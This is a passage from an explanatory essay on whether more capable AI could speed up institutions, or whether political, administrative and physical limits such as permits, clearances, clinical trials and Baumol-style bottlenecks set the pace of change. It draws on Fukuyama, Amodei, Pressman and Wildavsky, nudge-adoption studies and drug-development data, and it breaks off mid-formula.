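# Can more intelligent machines speed up institutions, or do physical and political limits set the pace of social change?

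## What is the disagreement about?

Implementing a policy or design involves budgets, permits, negotiations, hiring and construction, and it often takes longer than working out what to do. The disagreement is about how much of that time would be saved if AI became far better than people at reasoning and planning. One view is that little would be saved, because a better planner would still have to wait for permits, politics, habits and building work. The other view is that AI could also do the administrative work, broker the agreements and direct the machines, which would shorten most of the delay.

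### A city without clean water

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues the sceptical view in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a column of October 2025. At a presentation, he had heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the cognitive abilities of a human being, would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay higher charges for a new one, unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets torn up for pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Many poor countries also have "water mafias", who carry weapons, buy water where it is cheap and resell it at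 extortionate prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine may understand these obstacles but "will have no way of overcoming" them.

Fukuyama described a real case of this problem, in the southern Indian city of Hyderabad, in *Bad Mandates and Dirty Water* (The American Interest, 2013). The city's water board supplied less than half of even the rationed demand, and many residents had water for only a few hours a day. The system lost about half of the water it distributed, some through leaks but more through theft, mostly by poorer residents. The World Bank and other donors proposed handing the system to a private operator. Politicians who represented a million and a half slum dwellers objected that prices for the poor would rise. Many politicians also defended the illegal taps as the slums' only reliable supply. Having large users subsidise small ones could have met the objection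 about prices, but the board could not convince people it could run such a scheme.

Fukuyama returned to the subject in March 2026, in a column called *What AI Hypists Miss*. Its opening, reprinted in Memex's *Friday 27 March, 2026* (2026), adds the example of Dhaka to that of Hyderabad. (Nguyen and Hilderbrand's *Water for the Poor* (2023), a Stanford teaching case that Fukuyama helped to supervise, also examines Dhaka's utility.) He rules out a lack of technology or money as the explanation, since the technology exists and international development institutions have been willing to pay. The columnist Mihir Sharma (2026) writes much the same of Indian cities in general, arguing that they have ideas, expertise and funds but lack elected leaders with the power to tax and the authority to act.

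Fukuyama uses the example to argue more generally that intelligence is not the binding constraint on economic growth. A binding constraint is the factor that sets the pace now, so that more of anything else changes little. He reasons that people today already have more combined cognitive ability than ever before, and that the way this ability interacts with the material world limits growth. The planet would run short of land, water and energy if the large economies grew at 10 percent a year. New products need repeated prototypes because no machine can fully simulate how real materials behave. Politics also limits growth. He expects "huge productivity gains" from AI, but doubts that growth will reach the 10, 15 or 20 percent a year that some people in the industry foresee. Growth of 2 to 3 percent counts as substantial today.

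The argument has some weaknesses. The fact that people have more cognitive ability than ever doesn't show that still more would add little, since a country can have more doctors than ever and still be short of them. Fukuyama also wavers about what the city lacks. Right after saying that a machine could not overcome the politics, he writes that the missing thing is "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X". Intelligence should help a good deal if the city lacks a plan, but if it lacks consent, even an excellent plan may never be carried out. Hyderabad seems mostly to have lacked consent, though people withheld it partly because nobody trusted the water board to administer a fair deal.

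### How much does being smarter help?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had treated the same question as a matter of degree a year earlier, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economists' notion of a marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. Amodei proposes asking what the marginal returns to intelligence are, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when people apply more intelligence to it, and over what period.

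The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, runs in millions of copies, and takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give people instructions. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In 2024 Amodei thought that very capable AI could come as early as 2026. By December 2026, whether it exists is no longer the main uncertainty. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that in four years models had gone from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved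 some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The open question is how much these systems can get done when they have to work through offices, councils and building sites.

Amodei lists five things that would limit even a country of geniuses. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and human conversations run at rates that nobody can alter much, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even an enormous computer can predict only slightly further ahead than a modest one. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, as well as a well-behaved AI's refusal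 to take short cuts that would do harm. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both worked technically. The fifth and hardest limit is physical law, since no amount of intelligence makes it possible to travel faster than light.

Over a longer period, Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen. He writes that intelligence is at first "heavily bottlenecked" by the other factors but "increasingly routes around" them, even if they never disappear completely. A new laboratory method might replace slow experiments on live animals, and a bigger particle accelerator might supply the missing measurements. AI might also help improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He estimates that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

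Some of these detours around political obstacles lead to other political obstacles. Creating a new jurisdiction for trials, for example, requires a legislature to act, whereas a new laboratory method requires a discovery. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a January 2025 reply to Amodei, makes roughly this complaint. People have had creative ideas for fixing American health care for decades, and an AI would have more of them, but whether such ideas would influence the political process is a separate question.

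A workaround can also achieve less than the original plan. The International Growth Centre's *Policy Options for Expanding Urban Water Sanitation* (2026) describes a trade-off between the quality of a water or sanitation technology and the amount of government involvement it needs. A city that cannot agree on a piped network may still manage to provide chlorine tablets or household filters. Its residents would be better off, but they would not have the system the engineer intended.

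Amodei himself is "not as confident" that AI can address inequality and economic growth as he is that it can invent technologies, because an economy involves so many constraints from humans, including corruption and weak institutions. He calls growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries a "dream scenario". He is also "not nearly as confident" about AI improving courts and public services, or helping citizens find common ground, as he is about biology. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), thinks legal and institutional constraints will limit AI more than Amodei expects.

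Amodei notes that individuals tend to adopt health and consumer technologies they can choose for themselves, while the technologies that truly stall tend to depend on collective political decisions. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa through the market. Water mains, Fukuyama's chosen example, require a collective decision, so on this case the two men are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagree more clearly about medicine and about growth as a whole.

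### Four kinds of delay

Amodei's category of "constraints from humans" includes trial regulations, patients' distrust and ministers' refusals. This is too broad for working out what AI could speed up, because a machine could complete forms a thousand times faster than a clerk without persuading a patient or a minister.

Sorting delays by what would end them is more useful. If nobody knows what to do, the delay ends when someone finds the answer. If administrative work (drafting, checking, scheduling, billing, keeping records) is holding things up, the delay ends when someone has done it. Delays from lack of agreement or authority end when the people whose consent is needed have given it, or when somebody acquires the power to go ahead without them. Delays from physical time end when the process is complete, for example when concrete has set or a trial's follow-up period is over. Among Amodei's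 limiting factors, the need for data and intrinsic complexity mostly cause delays from not knowing what to do, while the speed of the outside world and physical laws mostly cause delays from physical time.

| In the water example | Kind of delay | What more intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a good system | Not knowing what to do | Little, since engineers already know |
| Surveys, tenders, billing, tracing leaks | Administrative work | A great deal |
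| Ratepayers, unions, businesses, the finance minister | Lack of agreement | Better offers, which people can still refuse |
| Armed water sellers | Lack of authority | Little, unless police and courts are willing to act |
| Digging up streets and laying pipe | Physical time | Fewer mistakes and less idle time, but the digging remains |

The table has no separate row for money because outside lenders were willing to fund projects in Hyderabad and Dhaka, and the remaining disagreement was about who would eventually pay.

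Some obstacles that seem administrative are political. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Solve India's Water Utility Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that 31 to 38 percent of Indian utilities' water earns no revenue, and recommends using AI to reduce that share. Tracing lost water is administrative work when the cause is a cracked pipe. But in Hyderabad, the larger part of the loss was theft that politicians openly defended. Even if a machine had quickly mapped every illegal tap in the city, the water board would still have faced the same politicians.

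What looks like a clash of interests can also be partly distrust of a weak administration. In Fukuyama's example, the poor had reason to fear higher prices as long as nobody could credibly promise them a subsidy. If AI made it easy to work out who would lose from a reform, pay each household what it was owed, and let anyone check that the payments had arrived, some of the opposition might fall away. This seems the best case for optimism about the example. But such payments wouldn't win over people who gain from things as they are and would lose more than anyone is willing to pay them, and the water sellers may well be such people.

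Authority can also shift. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama said that nobody would want to give up power on a computer's advice, but that people will probably, at some point, let machines make decisions with serious consequences for human beings. If he is right, the set of people who must consent to a change is not fixed. He also doubted how capable AI will be, saying that political intelligence is "completely contextual" and that it would be very hard for a computer to extract such knowledge from its surroundings. His water example doesn't depend on this doubt, because it assumes that the machine understands the politics perfectly well.

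### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that "the real world is slow" may mean that physical and political limits exist, that these limits will keep change to its historical pace, or that nothing can change the limits. These claims are quite different in strength, and people often use evidence for the weakest to support the other two.

Nobody in this debate denies that limits exist. Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". In early 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the models' abilities are growing fast and that the models are spreading through the economy as a result. He said this spread is faster than for any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast". For example, a large company has to take even a popular AI tool through legal, security and compliance checks before its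 staff can use it. Amodei already accepts that such delays happen, so another example of one is no objection to his view.

The claim that limits keep change to its historical pace is about rates, so showing that each project has a minimum duration isn't enough to establish it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view close to this claim. A new drug might need about a year from start to finish, however clever its inventors are, and Amodei accepts a delay of about that length. But many drugs can go through their year at the same time, so medicine as a whole could still move far faster than it ever has. A fixed delay determines how soon the first result arrives, but it limits the overall rate only where projects have to follow one another or need the same scarce resource. Amodei thinks a century of biology might fit into ten years, though he is very sceptical that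 it could fit into one, because some experiments have to wait for others. Whether water systems could speed up in the same way depends on how many cities can negotiate and dig at once.

Fukuyama's own figures count against the general claim that nothing can move the limits. Between 1990 and 2009, China raised the share of its urban population with access to tap water from 48 to 96.1 percent. Phnom Penh's water utility recovered from a state at least as bad as that of Hyderabad's. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), it had been insolvent, its network had reached about a fifth of residents, and more than half of the treated water had gone missing. These places managed without AI, so the obstacles were movable. But their governments were able to carry out their decisions, and Fukuyama's point is that having a plan does not give a government this ability. He told Walker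 that something doable in China may not be doable in India, or may be doable in one Indian state but not in the next.

Other critics think Amodei may overstate the limits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent the bottlenecks he lists. That's a fair question, but we can doubt that a bottleneck is permanent without knowing how to remove it. Amodei's most difficult case is polio, which well-funded campaigns are still trying to eradicate in the most remote places even though, by his count, a vaccine has existed for 50 years. He expects most of the benefits of AI to spread much faster. Improvements to a disputed municipal water system would probably come at a pace closer to that of polio eradication than to that of signing up for software.

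## Why do policies known to work often go unimplemented?

Opposition can stall a policy, as when ratepayers, unions and armed water sellers all stand to lose from a water system. But policies also stall when nearly everyone involved supports them and the money is available. Political scientists have studied such failures since the early 1970s, and economists have more recently counted how often governments act on evidence they themselves helped produce.

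### Three thousand jobs for Oakland

In 1966 the US Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration announced public works in Oakland, California, that would create 3,000 jobs. It had $23 million to spend and wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973) suggests that by 1972 the agency had spent roughly $10 million and created at most 100 jobs, few of which went to the people it meant to help.

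One of the main projects was an aircraft maintenance hangar. The EDA would pay the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, to build it, the Port would lease it to World Airways, and the airline would hire local unemployed people. The EDA wanted the right to take money back if the hiring fell short, but World Airways rejected any such clause and agreed only to submit a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port asked for nearly $5 million more to cover a cost overrun. The EDA tried to use this request to get firmer promises about jobs, then turned it down in early 1969. The airline then replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

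The training scheme needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a state agency. They reviewed and negotiated it for nearly two years, until the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it.

The EDA had money for its work in Oakland, local people seemed well disposed, and there appeared to be little conflict, as O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland*. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 30 decision points and 70 separate clearances, meaning consents that a participant had to give. People who shared the aim had other projects, disagreed about who should lead, followed different legal procedures, or agreed but had no power to act. The EDA had sent a special task force to speed things up, but the agency's staff in Washington apparently didn't share the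 task force's urgency, according to Miernyk (1977) in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*.

The programme as a whole may not have failed as badly as the hangar did. The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, wrote to the *New York Times* to protest its favourable review of the book, citing a report from the Port that a new marine terminal and industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them held by minorities. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the available employment statistics covered five counties rather than Oakland alone. He puts the EDA's spending in Oakland at more than $26 million, on 53 projects, by the end of 1972. The Port had an interest in reporting a high number of jobs, and some of them might have come without federal money. The case is therefore better evidence about delay than about the final number of jobs.

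### The arithmetic of seventy clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky used a simple calculation to show why the number of clearances matters. If each of the 70 clearances independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*⁷⁰. At 99 percent each, this is about 50 percent. At 80 percent each, which most people would regard as good odds, it is about 1 in 6 million.

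Governments do sometimes finish projects that need dozens of signatures, though these figures imply that they almost never would. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The assumption that approvals are independent is especially doubtful, since an agency that has approved the first stage of a project will often be more willing to approve the second.

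Elinor Bowen had made a similar reply in 1982, using the same probability theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion. She argued that officials can ask again after a refusal, package several clearances together, win over a few participants early so that others follow, or scale the policy down. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success and an official can try three times, the chance of three refusals is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Each clearance then succeeds 99.2 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 57 percent.

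| Chance of success at each attempt | All 70 clearances, one attempt each | All 70 clearances, up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 93% |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 57% |

Combining clearances can help as much. If an official groups the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with an 80 percent chance of approval per attempt, three attempts at each give a 92 percent chance of getting them all. But a package may include something that each party objects to. If the chance of approval per attempt falls to 60 percent, the chance of getting them all drops to about 52 percent, slightly worse than asking for each clearance separately.

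Retrying helps only when a refusal is accidental, such as when a document is missing or a reviewer was too busy to read the file. Someone who opposes the project will keep refusing. Suppose that one refusal in four comes from a committed opponent, so that each clearance has a 5 percent chance of meeting one. Even with unlimited attempts, each clearance can then succeed at most 95 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all 70 is 2.8 percent. That is far better than 1 in 6 million, but the project still nearly always fails. If only one refusal in twenty comes from a committed opponent, unlimited attempts raise the chance to about 50 percent.

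AI makes it easy to resubmit a refused application. A system that can read a refusal, find the defect in the application and send back a corrected version the same afternoon would remove many accidental refusals, and it might prevent others by checking applications beforehand. This would help a great deal where accidents are the problem. However, reviewers need to keep up, and they will have many more applications to read if every applicant can resubmit without effort. Once only deliberate refusals remain, trying again doesn't help, and the applicant has to offer something different or find a way to proceed without the opponent's consent.

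Oakland probably had both kinds. World Airways wouldn't accept a clause that put its money at risk, however often the EDA raised it. Faster paperwork seems more likely to have helped with the long review of the training scheme, although that also ended in a veto.

Making paperwork easier also saves time when everyone eventually approves. Seventy consecutive clearances would take about four years at three weeks each, but seven months at three days each.

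### Tested messages that cities stopped sending

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up every suitable trial that US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. This sample is a much better guide to how often good policies go unused than a single case chosen because it went wrong. It covers 73 randomised trials in 67 departments of 30 cities. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change in how a city puts a request to people. For example, a department might send a simplified letter to some drivers with overdue traffic fines, chosen at random, and the usual letter to the rest.

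The nudges worked modestly well, raising the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15 percent. Conditions for adopting them were also unusually good. The messages were cheap to send, and city staff had helped design them and had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Staff also generally knew the results, and 14 of the 15 who mentioned them years later remembered them correctly.

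Over a year starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had used a nudge from its trial after the trial ended. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. The average forecast from 118 people, most of them academic researchers, was close, at 32 percent.

The forecasters were much worse at predicting the reasons. They expected cities to adopt 13 percent of the nudges with the smallest effects and 49 percent of those with the largest. Cities actually adopted 17 and 38 percent, and the gap between those two figures could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Cities adopted a nudge from 30 percent of the trials that found a statistically significant benefit and from 25 percent of those that did not. Adoption was somewhat more common in larger cities and in departments that still employed someone who had worked on the trial.

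Whether a city adopted a nudge depended most on whether it had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted the nudge in 14 of 21 cases (67 percent) when the trial only changed the wording or layout of an existing message, but in only 6 of 52 (12 percent) when the message was new. That is a gap of 55 percentage points. The forecasters had expected 11, and even the government workers among them had expected only 22.

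The percentages for significant and insignificant results imply that cities adopted nine of the ten nudges that had clearly improved an existing message, but only one of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked. When cities didn't adopt a new message, they generally sent nothing.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. Someone in the department already has the job of sending the annual tax letter, so changing its text is easy. A new message goes out during the trial because people make a special effort, but when the trial ends, nobody has the job of continuing to send it.

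The researchers checked several other explanations. Printing and postage cannot explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails and texts. Differences in how well cities are run cannot fully explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. The cities did not choose at random which trials would use existing messages, so some hidden difference between the trials may still contribute to the gap, and 21 cases is a small number. But the gap did not shrink when the researchers controlled for the policy area, the size of the effect and other features of the trials.

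They also asked officials what would help them adopt successful nudges. Some came from cities that had dropped effective messages, and others from cities outside the study. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. One official explained that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, so unless a manager expected it, "it falls off their priority list".

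If cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, and the effects had lasted, the trials would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. They actually improved outcomes by about 0.89 points, a third as much.

An AI that wrote better letters or ran more accurate trials would have done little for these cities, which were already ignoring good results. An AI that handled the sending could do much more, by keeping the mailing list up to date, sending the message every month and checking the responses without adding to anyone's workload. DellaVigna and colleagues observe that some companies use systems that automatically adopt whichever version performs best, so nobody has to make a fresh decision. A city could similarly agree, before a trial, that the software will keep sending the winning message until someone stops it. A manager would still have to authorise this,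 but approval is easier to get for something that takes no staff time.

### When telling the mayor was enough

Evidence by itself sometimes changes policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with Brazilian mayors attending a conference. The researchers invited a random group to a session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, where the mayors heard evidence that the letters were cost-effective and received a template. The researchers surveyed the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that learning about the research had raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by about 10 percentage points.

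The Brazilian result may differ from the American ones because different people received the information. The American trials generally reported to departments and their staff, some of them senior, while the Brazilian session went straight to mayors, who can set their staff's priorities. The template also saved the mayors some work. Even so, most of the mayors who learned about the letters didn't change their policy because of it. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was more persuasive in places that already sent a letter. That would fit their own finding, but they caution that a different model explains the data about as well.

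The experiment suggests that AI could improve policy by giving better advice. A mayor with an AI adviser could hear about such a policy at any time, and receive a draft letter and a list of addresses with it. A 10-point effect on each of many cheap policies would add up. But the advice has to reach someone who can act on it, and the experiment tested tax reminders, which few people would organise to resist.

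### Could AI know what local people know?

Another explanation for failed policies is that their designers know too little about local conditions. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning. He wrote that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of a temporary opportunity. Such facts change constantly and are lost when officials combine them into statistics. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to take account of conditions in the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, for instance, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

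James C. Scott, a political scientist, extended the argument to government schemes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). States make simplified records, such as land maps and permanent surnames, to tax and govern people. Scott thinks disasters happen when powerful planners try to make the world as simple as their records. In one of his examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with neat rows of a single kind of tree. The first crop did very well, but later ones grew badly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that had kept the soil healthy.

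Such schemes ignore what Scott calls *metis*, a Greek word he uses for the practical skill people acquire by doing something for years in a particular place. He points out that workers can nearly halt a factory by following the rule book exactly, because the rules leave out so much of what workers normally do.

AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. A computer can now track the free space on every ship, and an AI system can read thousands of individual complaints, inspection reports and repair logs without reducing them to an average. It could also interview every household on a street. Hayek objected to deciding everything at the centre, but AI can also be used locally. A water engineer or clerk could use it to combine their own knowledge with expertise from elsewhere, which is close to what Hayek wanted.

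Practical skill is harder to collect, though it matters less than it used to that nobody can write it down. AI systems learn from examples as well as rules, so they can pick up patterns that experts can't explain. But someone has to record the examples first, and a good repair crew's habits may leave no record other than the repaired pipe.

Some local knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Nobody could have looked up how many unemployed people in Oakland would finish a training course that never opened. The cities in the nudge study had to run trials to find out which letters worked. AI can improve predictions and make trials cheaper, but institutions still have to observe how people respond.

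People also hide what they know. World Airways had little reason to reveal the toughest hiring terms it would accept. Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows, which officials counted because counting them was easier than measuring a house. Peasants responded by building homes with fewer openings. An AI that compared payrolls, meter readings and satellite images could expose a lot of concealment. People who lost out as a result would then have reason to change their behaviour again, or to fight for laws that kept their records private.

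The local-knowledge argument explains little about the American cities, where local staff had helped design the messages and knew the trial results. It better explains why a distant planner's scheme goes wrong than why a department stops using something that worked.

### Which kinds of delay were these?

Not knowing what to do contributed more to Oakland's problems than the discussion of clearances suggests. Pressman and Wildavsky thought the economic theory behind the programme was wrong. The EDA subsidised buildings in the hope that firms would later hire the right people, when it could have subsidised the wages of people the firms had actually hired. A wage subsidy would not have required a hangar, so nobody would have had to negotiate its lease or argue about the overrun. A cleverer planner might have seen this at the start, and designing policies that need fewer consents seems one of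 the most valuable uses of intelligence here.

Researchers were slow to work out how to improve implementation. Thirteen years after the book appeared, *Policy Recommendations for Multi-Actor Implementation* (O'Toole, 1986) found that the field had produced few well-developed recommendations and that some of its proposals contradicted one another.

Administrative work explains some of the time agencies spent reviewing the training scheme and much of the trouble with new messages in the nudge study. Lack of agreement kept the EDA from getting a binding promise from World Airways. The American cities had a milder problem of authority, since nobody objected to the messages but nobody had instructions to keep sending them. A manager could fix that with one decision, whereas solving the EDA's problem would have required the airline to accept a risk it didn't want.

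The time needed for physical work hardly mattered in either case. A city can send a letter in days. A hangar takes longer to build, but the contracts for this hangar's architectural plans were not signed until mid-1971, five years after the EDA's announcement. Faster construction would not have shortened those five years.

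## How much can one slow step hold back the whole?

However much some steps of a project speed up, the project still takes at least as long as the remaining steps. Suppose a project takes 10 years, 4 of which are spent on thinking and paperwork. If AI made those 4 years instant, the project would still take 6 years, making it about 1.67 times as fast. A more intelligent AI could speed the project up further only by shortening the other 6 years.

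Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation they can share. If a fraction *f* of the time is removed, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up requires removing 90 percent of the time. The rule applies to steps that follow one another, because when two steps run side by side, shortening the quicker one saves no time.

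As other steps get faster, people also have more reason to speed up whatever is still slow. Cutting 4 years from a 10-year project makes it 1.67 times as fast. Cutting another 4 leaves 2 years, making it five times as fast as at the start. A government might tolerate a two-year permit in a project that takes ten years, but find it much harder to defend when the whole project takes three.

### How much of a drug's development is waiting?

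Drug development is a good test because the stages are well documented and AI is already doing some of the early work. The American trade association BIO studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that getting from the first human trial to approval took 10.5 years on average.

| Stage | Purpose | Average length | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Checking safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
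| Phase 2 | Looking for signs that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Comparing it with a placebo or existing treatment in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% (approved) |

Laboratory and animal work before phase 1 often takes another three to six years. If it takes 4.5 years, the whole path takes 15, and an AI that did this early work instantly would make the path 1.43 times as fast. If the regulator's review were also instant, the path would be 1.63 times as fast.

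Tyler Cowen argued in early 2025 that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them becomes the binding constraint. But the FDA's review is the shortest stage in the table. Most of the time is spent producing the evidence the FDA requires. Some of that time goes to administrative work, such as signing contracts with hospitals and finding suitable patients, and some is physically necessary, because researchers have to wait to see how an illness develops. The FDA has the authority to decide how much evidence is enough.

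In his 2024 essay, Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller and shorter trial. The statistics support him. Researchers measure an effect by dividing the average difference between treated and untreated patients by the normal spread among patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, a simple trial needs about 390 patients in each group. Doubling the effect cuts that number to about a quarter, so an effect of 0.4 needs about 100 patients in each group and an effect of 0.8 needs about 25.

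Finding a rare side effect takes many patients, however well the drug works. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. Testing a drug for a slow disease also takes time, even if the drug is strong. To show that a pill prevents dementia, researchers have to wait until enough people without the pill develop dementia. AI could help by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the disease, but the regulator would have to accept that sign as evidence.

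### What did the COVID vaccines show?

Amodei's main evidence is the COVID vaccines, which reached the public in under a year. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. The phase 3 trial began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December.

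Choosing the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days out of roughly eleven months, so a better designer could have saved almost no time. The savings came from the other steps. Companies ran stages in parallel that they would normally run in sequence, governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the FDA reviewed Moderna's application in less than three weeks. Vaccines usually take about a decade, and most of that time is evidently not physically necessary.

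The vaccines fit Amodei's argument about large effects only in part. Moderna's trial could end quickly because the result was so lopsided, with 185 COVID cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group. But it still needed about 30,000 volunteers, since most people would not catch the virus within a few months. It also helped that infections were spreading fast, which isn't true of most diseases, and that scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. The vaccine first received emergency authorisation, and full approval came later.

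Amodei thinks approval could have come in about two months. Moderna gave its two injections four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after the second, which already adds up to three months. Approval in two months would have required the FDA to accept less follow-up or a different kind of trial, such as one in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI could have prepared the case for such a change, but the FDA would still have had to agree to it.

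### Have AI-designed drugs moved faster?

The drug rentosertib is one of the best-documented cases. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and reached human trials in under 30 months. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The first two phases of testing took about as long as inventing the drug, and the largest trial was still to come.

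Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trials of AI-discovered molecules in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. The molecules succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. AI seems to have improved at making safe molecules before it improved at choosing the right biological target.

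We can learn little about current systems from this evidence, because the molecules come from AI far weaker than what is available in late 2026. A drug designed now and tested at the usual pace would reach approval in about 2037.

Better drugs could still speed up medical progress without shortening any trials. According to BIO's figures, only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate and nothing else changed, nearly 16 percent would be approved, so the same number of drugs entering phase 1 would yield twice as many new medicines. But no individual medicine would arrive sooner, and hospitals would have to find volunteers for twice as many phase 3 trials.

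### From time to output

Economists similarly ask how much richer a country would become if AI did part of its work at no cost. The answer depends on whether people can make up for a shortage of one thing with plenty of another.

William Baumol described the problem in the 1960s using musicians. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Jones (2025) applies this to AI and argues that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

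Suppose an economy uses half its labour to make goods and half to provide services, and people always want the two in equal amounts. If workers in the goods sector become ten times as productive, the economy can move most of them into services, and total output rises 1.82 times. Services now use 91 percent of all labour. If the remaining goods workers then become ten times as productive again, total output rises by only another 9 percent.

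Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model multiplies together the quality of each task that goes into a product, much as Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied the chances of clearances in Oakland. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that the model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If a product needs ten tasks and workers do each at 90 percent of full quality, the product has 35 percent of its potential value. If AI does nine of them perfectly, the value rises to 90 percent, and only improving the tenth task can raise it further. If workers do that task at 30 percent of full quality, the product has 30 percent of its potential value even when the other nine are done perfectly.

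### What would free cognitive work add?

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves output finite.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use σ to work out what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity. Let *Y* be total output, *A* the work that becomes free, *B* all other work, and *a* and *b* fixed weights. If *k* stands for (1 − σ)/σ, the standard relationship between them is:

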